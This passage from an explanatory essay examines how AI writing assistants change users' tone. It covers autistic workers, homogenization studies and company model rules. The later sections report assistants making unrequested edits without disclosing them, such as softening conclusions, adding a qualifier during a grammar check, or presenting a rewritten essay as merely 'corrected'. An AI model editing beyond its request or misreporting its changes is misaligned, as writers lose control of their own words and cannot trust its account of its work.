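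A job coach who specializes in neurodivergent workers (including those who are autistic or have ADHD or dyslexia) then read the transcripts. She called some of GPT-4's advice perfect, such as keeping written records of a conflict with a supervisor. But she thought "be approachable" would leave many autistic people unsure what to do. GPT-4's advice also tended to depend on difficult meetings going well, and included no plan for a supervisor who refused. She had no such reservations about the student's answers.

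Jang and colleagues attribute this disagreement to two views of disability. Coaches tend to help people fit into workplaces as they are, while the participants wanted support that started from their own perspective. That may explain part of the disagreement, but several of the coach's objections were about whether the advice would work. The participants rated the advice within minutes and had no chance to find out whether it did. The study shows that the advice appealed to a small group of people, many with few alternatives, but not whether it helped them.

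### What users have reported since

GPT-4 is long out of date, and later research has looked at how autistic people use assistants on their own. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT and autism from between 2023 and 2025. Of the 239 kinds of benefit it identified, 86 involved translating between autistic and non-autistic styles, more than any other theme.

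One user wanted to tell a colleague, "Look, I contacted you about this 3 times in the past week", and that the people using the system were furious. ChatGPT instead wrote, "Based on what I can see, my segment is functioning correctly", and asked the colleague to take the lead. Ma and colleagues count this as a benefit. But the part the user quotes leaves out the three messages and the system's furious users, much as the polished version of Leila's letter left out her earlier complaints.

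Another user came to rely on ChatGPT for every email and called the result "the ultimate masking", meaning hiding autistic traits to fit in. The posts can't show how common either experience is, because the researchers couldn't confirm who wrote them and people who post may differ from those who don't. *Dream machine* (2026) reports a British government study in which neurodivergent workers were 25% more satisfied with AI assistants than other people were. The study covered assistants in general, so it is weak evidence about help with tone.

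According to research cited in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), neurodivergent users often find LLMs' default output too neurotypical (fitted to the non-autistic majority). Some respond by describing themselves in the system prompt.

Telling an assistant that the user is autistic can have side effects. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, gave six models everyday dilemmas, with and without a statement that the user was autistic, and collected 345,000 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 15.5% of the time without the statement and 74.4% with it. Across the six models, the statement made this advice about 2.4 times as common. It also made most models somewhat more likely to advise against confronting someone, but it had little effect on whether they advised being honest with a friend or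 correcting a colleague's mistake.

The models were older and had to choose between two actions, so the experiment doesn't show how disclosure would change the wording of an email. But it suggests that a worker who mentions autism may get advice to avoid a difficult conversation when they wanted help having it.

Wohn and colleagues also showed examples to 11 autistic adults. One summed up the cautious advice as "Hold back, blend in, conceal, don't feel", while another welcomed it as protection against burnout. Some judged the advice more favorably after reading the model's reasons. This is a risk for any assistant that explains norms, because a plausible explanation can win people over to poor advice.

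### The double empathy problem

When an assistant tells an autistic worker that a message is too blunt, it makes the worker responsible for fixing any misunderstanding. Milton (2012), an autistic sociologist, argues in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* that people with very different outlooks misread each other, so the problem lies in their interaction rather than in a deficit in the autistic person. He calls this the double empathy problem.

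Such breakdowns are common for autistic people but rare for non-autistic people, who can blame them on the other person's autism. Autistic people have to learn how the majority thinks to get by, while the majority has little need to learn how autistic people think. Milton also argues that social life doesn't follow a fixed set of rules, because people work out what a remark implies as they interact.

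Several studies support the claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people too. In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) showed members of the public videos of people recounting emotional events. Viewers had more trouble following the emotions of autistic narrators. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) had 102 non-autistic students rate filmed conversations, and the students tended to rate non-autistic people most favourably. *Communication in Autistic Adults*, a review, reports that rapport improves when autistic people talk to one another. Eye contact and small signs of listening are associated with better rapport between non-autistic people but worse rapport between autistic people.

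Some psychologists have urged caution about the theory, and most of this evidence comes from speech and faces, which email lacks. Advice on tone can still be useful even if the theory is right, because a writer may want warning of a misunderstanding even when the manager is as much to blame for it.

NeuroBridge, the tool that Haroon and colleagues built, trains non-autistic people instead. They chat with an AI character that writes directly and takes language literally, and get feedback on their replies. After using it, all 12 participants described autism as a social difference that "needs understanding by others". The study didn't measure whether they treated autistic colleagues differently at work afterward. Most also accepted the character as an accurate portrayal of autism, which would be a problem if it were a stereotype.

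Ma and colleagues suggest that assistants could annotate autistic people's messages instead of rewriting them, for instance with a label explaining that directness signals honesty, not aggression. This would shift some of the adjusting to the reader. But the label might also reveal the writer's autism to a colleague, and it would be false whenever the writer was angry. Writers would need to decide for themselves whether to attach it.

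### What masking costs

If masking harms people, an assistant that masks for them might add to the harm or relieve it. Most of the evidence comes from surveys. Cage and Troxell-Whitman (2019) surveyed 262 autistic people in *Understanding the Reasons, Contexts and Costs of Camouflaging for Autistic Adults*. Mental health was poorer both among those who masked heavily everywhere and among those who masked only in some settings. In *The relationship between camouflaging and mental health*, van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2023) found a moderate link between the two in 352 autistic adults. *Mental Health as a Key Mediator for Outcomes in Postsecondary Education*, a study of 140 others, found that better performance at school and work was associated with worse mental health, the reverse of the usual pattern.

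These links don't prove that masking causes the distress, since anxiety may lead people to mask more. The effect may also be small, as *Is social camouflaging associated with anxiety and depression in autistic adults?* found that masking explained only a little about people's symptoms beyond what their autistic traits and age explained. *Multimodal evidence and technology−enabled accommodations for autistic adults* cites a study of twins in which more masking went with higher long-term levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. Comparing twins makes family background an unlikely explanation, but stress could still lead people to mask.

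None of these studies measured masking by software, which may have different effects. Masking takes constant self-monitoring, and an assistant can take over some of that work. This may be a relief if the effort causes the harm, but if the harm comes from feeling that colleagues know only a performance, making the performance more convincing could worsen it. The user who wrote of "the ultimate masking" had this second problem. ChatGPT made the emails easier to write, but the user no longer felt present in them.

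### One blunt message, two kinds of help

Suppose Jonas, who is autistic, writes to his colleague Ines:

> There are three errors in your budget, including the totals on page 2. Fix them before it goes to the client.

He asks an assistant whether this sounds all right. It might return a new version without comment:

> Hi Ines, thanks so much for all your work on the budget! I spotted a few small things you might want to look at when you have a moment, including the totals on page 2.

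Ines is unlikely to take offence at this, but she may think the errors are minor and send the budget to the client uncorrected. Jonas doesn't learn what, if anything, was wrong with his version, and will have to ask again next time.

The assistant could instead explain how the message may come across:

> Ines may read this as a reprimand, because it opens with her mistakes and ends with an order. If you two usually write like this, she may find it clear. A greeting, or "Could you fix them", would soften it. I'd keep the error count and the deadline either way.

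Jonas can now add the greeting, turn the order into a question, or send the message as it is.

In *TwIPS* (Haroon and Dogar, 2024), eight autistic people tried two features of a texting app. Preview predicted how the recipient might react, and Suggest offered softer wording. When asked whether they would like to keep using each feature, participants gave Preview an average of 5.88 out of 7 and Suggest 5.13. With eight people, that gap could easily be due to chance, but their comments help explain it. One participant said Preview taught her what other people might find rude, which she could apply to later messages. She also objected that Suggest had hidden her preference for a small party. It had changed a reply asking whether inviting more people was "necessary" into an open question about whether to keep the party small or invite everyone. Suggest sometimes removed the point of a message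 in this way.

An accurate warning from Preview could still miss what the writer wanted. When Preview warned one person that her message might seem dismissive because it showed a dislike of large groups, she replied that this was her point. Any such explanation is also a guess about a reader the assistant has never met. Telling Jonas that "people find this rude" would present one office's custom as a fact about people in general, whereas saying that Ines may object, and why, leaves him free to disagree.

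Explanations also take time to read. One participant compared the automatic warnings to the sword of Damocles. At the end of a long day, Jonas may just want an email he can send. An assistant could offer him a rewrite that keeps every fact and marks its changes, with the explanation available if he wants it.

### Whether a request made under pressure should count

The main arguments for such a tool are access, privacy and control. Few workers have a job coach, while a short exchange with GPT-4 cost about three cents in 2023. Workers can ask as often as they like without a colleague knowing, and they can ignore the answer. But privacy depends on who runs the software. Curry and colleagues interviewed 11 family members and professionals who support autistic workers and workers with intellectual or developmental disabilities. They warn that tools meant to make the workplace easier to understand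 can expose workers to employer surveillance. If Jonas's employer provides the assistant, the employer may have a record of every time he asked whether he sounded rude.

The main argument against it is that Jonas does all the adjusting. Like a manager who sees only Americanized versions of Haruka's emails, Ines won't learn how Jonas normally writes. An autistic colleague who writes without an assistant may also seem even ruder by comparison.

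Refusing Jonas's request for softer wording would leave the pressure on him in place and take away one way of coping with it. That holds even if, as a critic might also object, he asks only because he fears for his job and the request doesn't show what he really wants. Jonas may also have judged his situation correctly. He can prefer blunt messages, resent having to soften them, and still decide that this one isn't worth a quarrel. Meera makes a similar choice when she asks for standard English.

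The case is harder if Jonas has come to believe that his natural way of writing is defective. Milton describes how people can absorb others' negative view of them until it becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. The assistant should still help, since it would be condescending to second-guess his request because he is autistic. But it shouldn't reinforce his belief by calling a draft wrong when the concern is that Ines might dislike it. Even if he has accepted a hundred rewrites, the assistant should ask before softening the next message, because its earlier advice may have helped form his preference for a softer tone.

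Wohn and colleagues borrow a test from research on online consent, under which consent should be voluntary, informed, reversible, specific and not burdensome. Jonas's request for help with one email to Ines can meet that standard, but a permanent setting that his employer switches on would not. Jang and colleagues worry that supervisors may start requiring autistic staff to use such tools, in which case the request would be the employer's rather than the worker's.

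Curry and colleagues argue that employers should make expectations explicit before anyone suffers for breaking them. If Jonas's team agreed that error reports can be short and need no greeting, he could send Ines his original message without asking anyone how it sounds.

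## Whether writing as a whole is becoming more alike

Jonas's wording mainly affects him and Ines. But if millions of people accept similar edits, texts by different writers may become more alike, which researchers call homogenization. In August 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study by Sourati and colleagues, who analyzed over 880,000 texts from seven collections and concluded that homogenization is already happening. Their evidence comes from a record of real writing over time, an experiment in which LLMs rewrote older texts, and tests of how much the rewritten texts still revealed about their authors.

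### Variation between texts since 2018

For the record over time, the researchers collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum, 379,583 articles from the American local news network Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. They scored each text on five measures of complexity. Four concern vocabulary, such as the number of words that occur only once, and the fifth is how far apart grammatically linked words stand. For each month they then calculated how much the scores differed from text to text:

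variance = average of (a text's score − the month's average score)²

Suppose the sentences of four newspaper columnists average 10, 14, 22 and 26 words. The average of these figures is 18 and their variance is 40. If an assistant moves each columnist halfway towards 18, the figures become 14, 16, 20 and 22. Their average stays at 18, but their variance falls to 10.

The researchers looked for a sudden change when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and for a change of trend afterwards. They also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped to predict the variance:

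| | Sudden change at release | Trend after release | AI use predicts variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | None detected | Faster decline | Yes |
| Local news | Sharp drop | Decline | No |
| Reddit stories | None detected | Decline | Yes |

Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, repeats the paper's description of "an immediate shock", but only local news showed one. On Reddit, the estimated immediate change was upward, though not statistically significant. ChatGPT is also unlikely to have caused an overnight change in local news, because reporters needed time to adopt it.

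The later decline is more convincing because it appears in all three collections, although in local news it only just reached significance (p = 0.049). Variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, and it fell almost three times as fast afterwards.

The link with AI use is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers identified AI-written texts with Binoculars, a program that flags text whose wording a language model can easily predict. The first 59 of the 83 months came before ChatGPT, so nearly everything the program flagged from those months must have been human writing. For those months, the test therefore compared the variance with the program's mistakes.

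Other changes could have reduced the variance. After 2022 many computer scientists began writing about the same subject, LLMs. New authors may have joined each site. Some of the measures depend on text length, so a narrower range of lengths would look like a narrower range of styles. People may also have posted stories written entirely by an LLM, which would make the forum more uniform even if everyone who still wrote their own stories wrote as before.

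### The same texts before and after rewriting

The rewriting experiment avoids these problems because it compares each text with its own rewrite. The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite them. One prompt asked the models to rephrase the text. Another asked for "the best syntax and grammar" and any other necessary revisions, which gave the models more freedom than a plain grammar check.

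Rewriting usually narrows the range of styles, but the model and the prompt make a difference. The paper's main results cover 12 combinations of model, prompt and type of text. Variance fell in 11 of them, and 10 of these falls were statistically significant. The paper's summary gives reductions of 21 to 50%, but the smallest of the ten significant falls was about 18%. In the twelfth combination, Llama 3 made the abstracts 23% more varied when asked to improve their syntax and grammar.

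The experiment shows that LLMs can cause convergence, which the record over time can't show. But it doesn't show how much convergence they have caused. In each combination, one model rewrote every text in full, and no writer could reject a change. Real writers use different products, ask for different things and keep some of their own phrases. The three models are also old now. Together, the two results make it likely that LLMs caused part of the decline in variety in real writing, but how much is unknown.

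### Guessing the author's traits

Sourati and colleagues then asked whether rewriting hides who wrote a text. They used writing by people whose traits they knew from questionnaires or public records, and trained programs to guess those traits. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both wrong guesses and missed cases. The last column is the share of the programs' advantage over random guessing that rewriting removed:

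| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The researchers put the average loss at about 6 points. The programs were never far above chance, so this was between a third and most of what they could detect.

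The errors also followed a pattern. After rewriting, the programs more often classified authors as Democrats and as older, male, agreeable, open to experience and strongly concerned with morality, and less often as extraverted or empathetic. The largest shifts were towards "Democrat" and "older".

The results for age, gender and party come from speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, in a collection that goes back to the 1870s, so they may not apply to emails or blog posts. The programs had also learned only from original texts. Chen and Chen found that a program retrained on polished messages recovered part of what it had lost, and retraining might help these programs too.

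Sourati and colleagues also report that rewriting erased many known links between traits and particular words. Some of these links hardly changed in size. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to make it statistically insignificant. The gap between women and men in the use of negative emotion words is a clearer case, shrinking from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations.

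Whether the loss is bad depends on who is reading. A psychologist who looks for signs of depression in people's writing would miss some of those signs. But an advertiser or employer who profiles people from their writing would also do so less accurately, and many writers would be glad of that. The researchers call these clues double-edged.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They analysed 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary was 18.9% more varied in 2024–2026 than in the previous three years, on a measure that adjusts for length. They say this contradicts the claim that LLMs reduce linguistic diversity.

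It doesn't, because they measured the variety of words within each paper, whereas Sourati and colleagues measured the differences between texts. If all four columnists adopt the same large vocabulary, each column becomes more varied, but the columns become more alike. Both trends appear in Sourati and colleagues' data, where average complexity rose as the variance fell. A richer vocabulary may also be a sign of AI use. Shan, Lee and Hao found in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) that texts LLMs wrote in full had far more varied vocabularies than human texts, while texts LLMs only edited showed a small increase.

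Kosch and colleagues ran one direct test of convergence. They repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year, took the first 2,000 words of each, and measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers. That share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began three conferences before any author could have used ChatGPT, and it disappeared in the year when AI use was probably highest. This is good evidence that LLMs have not made CHI papers repeat one another's exact phrases more often. It can't rule out broader similarities, such as shared sentence patterns with different words.

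Shared habits can also fade quickly. At the conference, "delve" became nine times as common between 2022 and 2024, but by 2026 it was back to its earlier level. Kosch and colleagues suspect that newer models use it less.

CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, and over these years it nearly tripled in size, attracted new authors and turned towards AI as a subject. The researchers did not follow the same authors over time, so they can't separate the effects of these changes from those of LLMs. They conclude that LLMs sped up an existing drift towards denser prose.

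A third study, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), doesn't fully match either of the other two. It sampled new websites from August 2022 to May 2025 and found that as AI text spread, the sites became more alike in meaning, but it found no significant evidence that they became more alike in style. The results may differ because many of these pages were probably written by AI from the start. People who ask for a whole page get the model's ideas as well as its style, unlike people who ask it to edit a draft that already contains their own ideas.

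### How much text AI has helped to write

Assistants can have a large effect on writing overall only if many people use them, and many now do. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025, and has since grown by 8.1. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most connected.

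Other estimates differ because they count different things. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues report signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. They counted the pages that a detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors, including missed AI text. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm Graphite estimates that the share of new English-language articles written mainly by AI has stayed at about half since early 2025.

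In science, most papers now show traces of AI help. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, worked this out from words that LLMs favour. If a share q of papers contains such a word, and earlier trends suggest that only a share p would have done so without LLMs, then

share of papers with AI help ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, when 33% would have been expected without LLMs. LLMs had therefore helped with at least 25% of abstracts, since the word appeared in 17 of every 67 that would otherwise have lacked it. Using many such words together detects more cases, and the estimate for whole papers reached 89%. The method assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, but some authors may have picked up the words from what they read.

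The share is similar in astronomy, at 87% of papers in the first half of 2026, according to *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026). Almost all authors who declared using AI said they used it for grammar, clarity or other language editing. Such figures count the papers in which an assistant was used, and it may have changed only a few sentences in each.

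Some of the models' habits are now visible across the web. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes became about twice as common between 2023 and 2026, and that phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as common, though these phrases are still rare.

### When each writer gains and the group loses

Early experiments found that AI help for individual writers could reduce variety across their work. Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with a base language model, or with one tuned on human feedback. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), essays written with the tuned model were more alike and less diverse in both words and content. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from an LLM. Those writers' stories were better individually but more similar to one another.

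Later work has examined which kinds of AI help make writing more alike. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) tested this with metaphors and found that diversity fell mainly when the AI supplied the ideas. When people generated the ideas themselves, a diverse group still produced a more diverse set of metaphors. But the experiments on autocomplete and on editing LLM drafts found that assisted texts were more alike, so people who use their own ideas may still end up with more similar styles.

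The example of the four columnists shows why writers might accept this. Suppose that a columnist who moves halfway to the average gains 2 points because the column is easier to read. But the newspaper becomes less varied and loses some readers, so each of the other three columnists loses 1 point (these values are invented for illustration).

| Columnists who edit | Result for each who edits | Result for each who doesn't |
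|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | – |

Each columnist gains 2 points by editing, whatever the others do. But if all four edit, each ends up 1 point worse off than if nobody had, and the variance of their sentence lengths falls from 40 to 10. This happens without any of them making a mistake, because none has a reason to consider the harm to the other three.

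Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) prove a more general version in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. In their model, writers weigh the benefits of a shared style against their attachment to their own, and also value being different from one another. Every writer who moves towards the shared style moves further than is best for the group, provided that others value the difference. Even writers who keep an unusual style lose the contrast with everyone else's.

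The result depends on that condition. If each edit took half a point from each of the other columnists instead of a full point, all four would end up half a point better off by editing. The loss to others may be close to zero for leave requests, since managers don't read them for variety. It is probably higher for fiction, opinion columns and application letters, where readers want to tell people apart. Thejaswi and colleagues did not measure these values in real writing, so their proof shows that the conflict can arise but not where it does.

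Their model also suggests adapting assistants to each writer as a remedy. In simulations, assistants that adapted fully left about three times as much variety as those that learned only from the whole group.

### Print, schooling and exclusion

A fall in variance is not in itself a harm, because writing norms have always changed and nobody regards every change as a loss. For example, CHI authors used the passive voice almost half as often in 2026 as in 1982, and most of that decline came before LLMs.

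Print and schooling also standardized language, which is partly why people who live far apart can read one another's writing. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) responds that LLMs differ in function and scale, because earlier technologies mainly stored and retrieved text while LLMs take part in reasoning and making arguments. This distinction has some merit. A dictionary shows how to spell "sorry", but an assistant may also decide whether Sam says it. The paper's argument is weaker about thought than about writing, because a narrower range of styles doesn't prove a narrower range of ideas. Assistants also have an advantage over print because the same product can write differently for each user.

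Less variation can also mean less exclusion. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 LLMs helped with 72% of biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and 37% of those from English-speaking countries. Before 2023, authors in the first group used words common in LLM writing much less often than authors in the second, but by 2025 the two groups used them almost equally. If reviewers used to mark down sound papers for their English, losing that difference is good for science. But authors in the first group, like Meera, benefit by adopting a standard that others set.

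### Telling harmless convergence from harmful

Measures of variance can't settle which of these views is right, because variance falls whether writers drop spelling mistakes or ways of showing respect. Researchers would also need to know what readers used the lost variation for. They could ask managers, editors or doctors to make real decisions from unedited and edited texts. The convergence is probably harmless if the edited texts lead to equally good or better decisions, but not if readers can no longer pick out the urgent complaint or the original applicant.

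Which groups change their writing also matters. The burden is fairly even when everyone shifts a little towards a common middle, but less so when one group adopts another's habits, as Indian writers partly did when autocomplete drew them towards American style. Researchers could check this by measuring how far each group has moved from its own earlier writing.

A longer experiment could show whether the effect lasts. Researchers might give a randomly chosen half of a group an assistant for a year and collect unaided writing from everyone before and after. Comparing each person's writing with their own earlier texts would avoid the problem of new authors and new subjects. If the people who had used the assistant still wrote differently from one another without it, they would have lost little permanently. The researchers could also show them the assistant's edits one by one and ask which they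 would keep. Convergence is easier to defend when people have seen and chosen the changes than when they never noticed them, though even an informed choice can leave others worse off, as it does among the columnists.

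## What AI companies' rules say about changing a user's words

Writers can judge only the edits they notice, and whether they notice an edit depends largely on the companies that build the assistants. Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents about how their models should behave, including how far a model may go when someone asks it to change a text. Before either document existed, Google annoyed many users by trying a more visible way of commenting on their words.

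### Google's inclusive-language warnings

In spring 2022, Google Docs began underlining words that might not be inclusive and suggesting alternatives, such as "police officers" for "policemen" and "property owner" for "landlord". Google introduced the warnings for business accounts and turned them on by default, though users could turn them off. Microsoft Word had similar checks, but they were off by default.

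Motherboard, Vice's technology site, found that the tool gave no warnings about an interview in which the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke used racist slurs. Its complaint was that the tool worked badly, as Just Not Sorry did when it underlined every "I think". Silkie Carlo, who directs the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, called the warnings intrusive and objected to a word processor giving them at all.

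Both complaints are reasonable, but unlike many rewrites, the warnings let writers see the norm that Google was applying. A writer who typed "landlord" could disagree with it and leave the word alone. An assistant that changed "landlord" to "property owner" while fixing the spelling would probably have caused less anger, mainly because fewer people would have noticed.

Showing people a warning they can ignore is more respectful than silently rewriting their words. It can still put pressure on them, especially if it reappears every time they use the word. Google also didn't explain in its warning who might feel excluded by "landlord", so the writer had no reason to weigh.

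### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which it uses in training to shape the values and behaviour of its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It gives the example of a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay. That user probably doesn't want radical changes, so making substantive edits to the content would interpret the request too liberally.

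The example protects the content of a user's writing better than its style. When an assistant changed Sam's "I need Thursday and Friday off" to "I would like to request leave", it kept the dates and the reason. A model could follow the example and still change how Sam comes across to Dana.

Two other passages are more relevant. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect preferences that users would never think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. Someone who writes in Indian English may well have a similar unspoken preference for staying in Indian English. They also want Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, without necessarily fixing them. The equivalent for an email would be to mention that the last line may sound harsh but leave it unchanged.

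On this account, users also have a right to make decisions within their own life and purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then do it the user's way. Choosing how to address a colleague seems at least as personal a decision.

The rules on honesty may cover some silent edits. Under these rules, Claude should not try to create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. If a student asks for a grammar check and Claude returns an essay with a milder conclusion, calling it "the corrected version", the student will take the milder conclusion for a correction. However, the honesty rules apply only to Claude's own assertions. If Claude writes an email for Sam that overstates what Priya has agreed to, Askell and Carlsmith leave the matter to the separate rules on avoiding harm.

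Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid encouraging "a homogenization of views", because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Elsewhere, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. But a model could help a Nigerian and an American defend opposite opinions and still write both arguments in the same tidy, courteous style.

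### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, changes often. The August 2026 update mainly covered teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). On 29 October, the company reorganized the whole document around five aims: models should follow what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company did this because models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

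The revision dropped most of the style rules, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). In their place is a broader expectation that the model follow relevant social and professional norms, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports is now part of "care". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. He regrets the loss of sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, which he thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat as matters of style.

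In an earlier version of its rules, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models that when a user asks them to transform a text, for instance by translating or reformatting it, they should change only what the user asked them to change. In a chat, they may point out other problems they notice. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to label the types of data in a piece of computer code that has a likely bug. The model should add the labels, leave the bug in place, and mention it afterwards.

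Under the rule, an assistant would translate Jonas's blunt note about the budget bluntly and then perhaps warn him about the tone. The rule is less useful for a request like "make this more professional", because the user has asked for a change of tone and the only question is how much to change it.

The same version forbids models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, including by selective emphasis, and describes the models' purpose as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". This rules out an assistant that secretly promotes a cause. It does less to prevent changes like those in the essays that became more neutral or the emails that became more apologetic, because a model can shift many texts in one direction without having an agenda.

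Most of the 2025 style rules concerned the model's own replies. By default, the model should sound like a courteous colleague and not be too casual, but it can answer "Yo!" to a user who opens with "yooooooooo". However, Askell and Carlsmith report that training a model in even a narrow behaviour often changes it broadly, so a model trained to sound like a polite colleague may make its users' writing sound that way too. According to its release notes, OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more conversational in January 2026 and more measured in February, and reduced its caveats in March. If these changes also affected the drafts ChatGPT wrote, people who relied on it for email may have sounded slightly different each month.

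### Whose manners the rules leave open

Neither the constitution nor the 2025 Spec has a rule for choosing between two sets of communication norms. The Spec mentions culture mostly as a topic of conversation. For example, a model that explains the jirga, a traditional Afghan council of elders, shouldn't add that modern courts ought to replace it.

If a request is ambiguous, the 2025 Spec has the model assume that the user's goals resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". This assumption works well enough for booking a hotel but badly for email, because a reasonable employee in Osaka and one in Chicago may want opposite changes to the same apology. The newer instruction to follow relevant social norms is similarly unclear when Haruka writes to an American manager, because the norms of both countries are relevant.

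There is a case for leaving this open. If a company in San Francisco wrote down how polite a Japanese email should be, it would impose one idea of Japanese manners on everyone who used its models. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to rules because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. But they accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and they favour rules where judgment may not be robust enough. In the experiments on grammar checks and polishing, several models showed poor judgment about tone. A firm rule could address this without specifying anyone's manners, by requiring a model to leave tone alone unless the user asks for a change, and to point out any change it makes.

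Such a rule would also have to bind the companies that build products on these models. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules above instructions from the developer whose app uses the model, and the developer's instructions above the user's. The 2025 rule against unrequested changes is a default that developers can override, so the maker of an email app could tell the model to make every message warmer, and the person writing the email may never see that instruction.

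OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. That may be true of an app that refuses to write about politics, since users will soon notice. It is less likely to be true of an app that adds an apology to each email, because users may not notice the norm it applies.

### Whether models follow the rules

Both companies present these documents as goals. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" and announces a set of tests for how well models follow it.

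*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the companies' own rules. AI models, including ones made by the company under examination, judged whether the answers complied. Even so, the audit found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

An overall score is a poor measure of editing, because a model could refuse every dangerous request and still rewrite people's conclusions. The experiment on finished essays is more informative. In a grammar edit, GPT-5-mini added "in the near term" to a student's claim. The 2025 rule would forbid that addition unless the expert's feedback had prompted it. A simple, direct test would be to give a model texts that are already correct, ask for one narrow change, such as British spelling, and count everything else that changed.

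### When an edit overrides the writer

People often call unwanted edits paternalistic. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for paternalism: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person hasn't consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will be good for that person.

Under the last condition, many bad edits don't count as paternalism. A model might add an apology because apologies are common in its training text, which isn't an attempt to benefit anyone, or a company might soften its users' emails to protect its own reputation. Such edits can still override the writer, so a rule against paternalism alone would miss them. Some refusals don't count as paternalism either. An assistant that declines to polish the threat to the former girlfriend does so for her sake, so the man can't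 complain that it is being paternalistic toward him.

Dworkin also separates interference with people's means from interference with their ends. A weak paternalist would make people wear seat belts if they care more about safety than convenience, because going without a belt defeats their own aim. A strong paternalist would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he really prefers to feel the wind in his hair, because the paternalist thinks that preference is mistaken.

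The wording of a letter is often part of its purpose, so an assistant that treats tone only as a means has already decided what the writer is trying to achieve. Leila wants the mould gone, but she also wants the landlord to know that she is angry. Removing her capital letters may serve the first aim at the expense of the second, and a tenant might rather wait another week for repairs than plead for them.

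OpenAI has moved towards this view. The October 2026 Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not act as if the user had already changed their mind.

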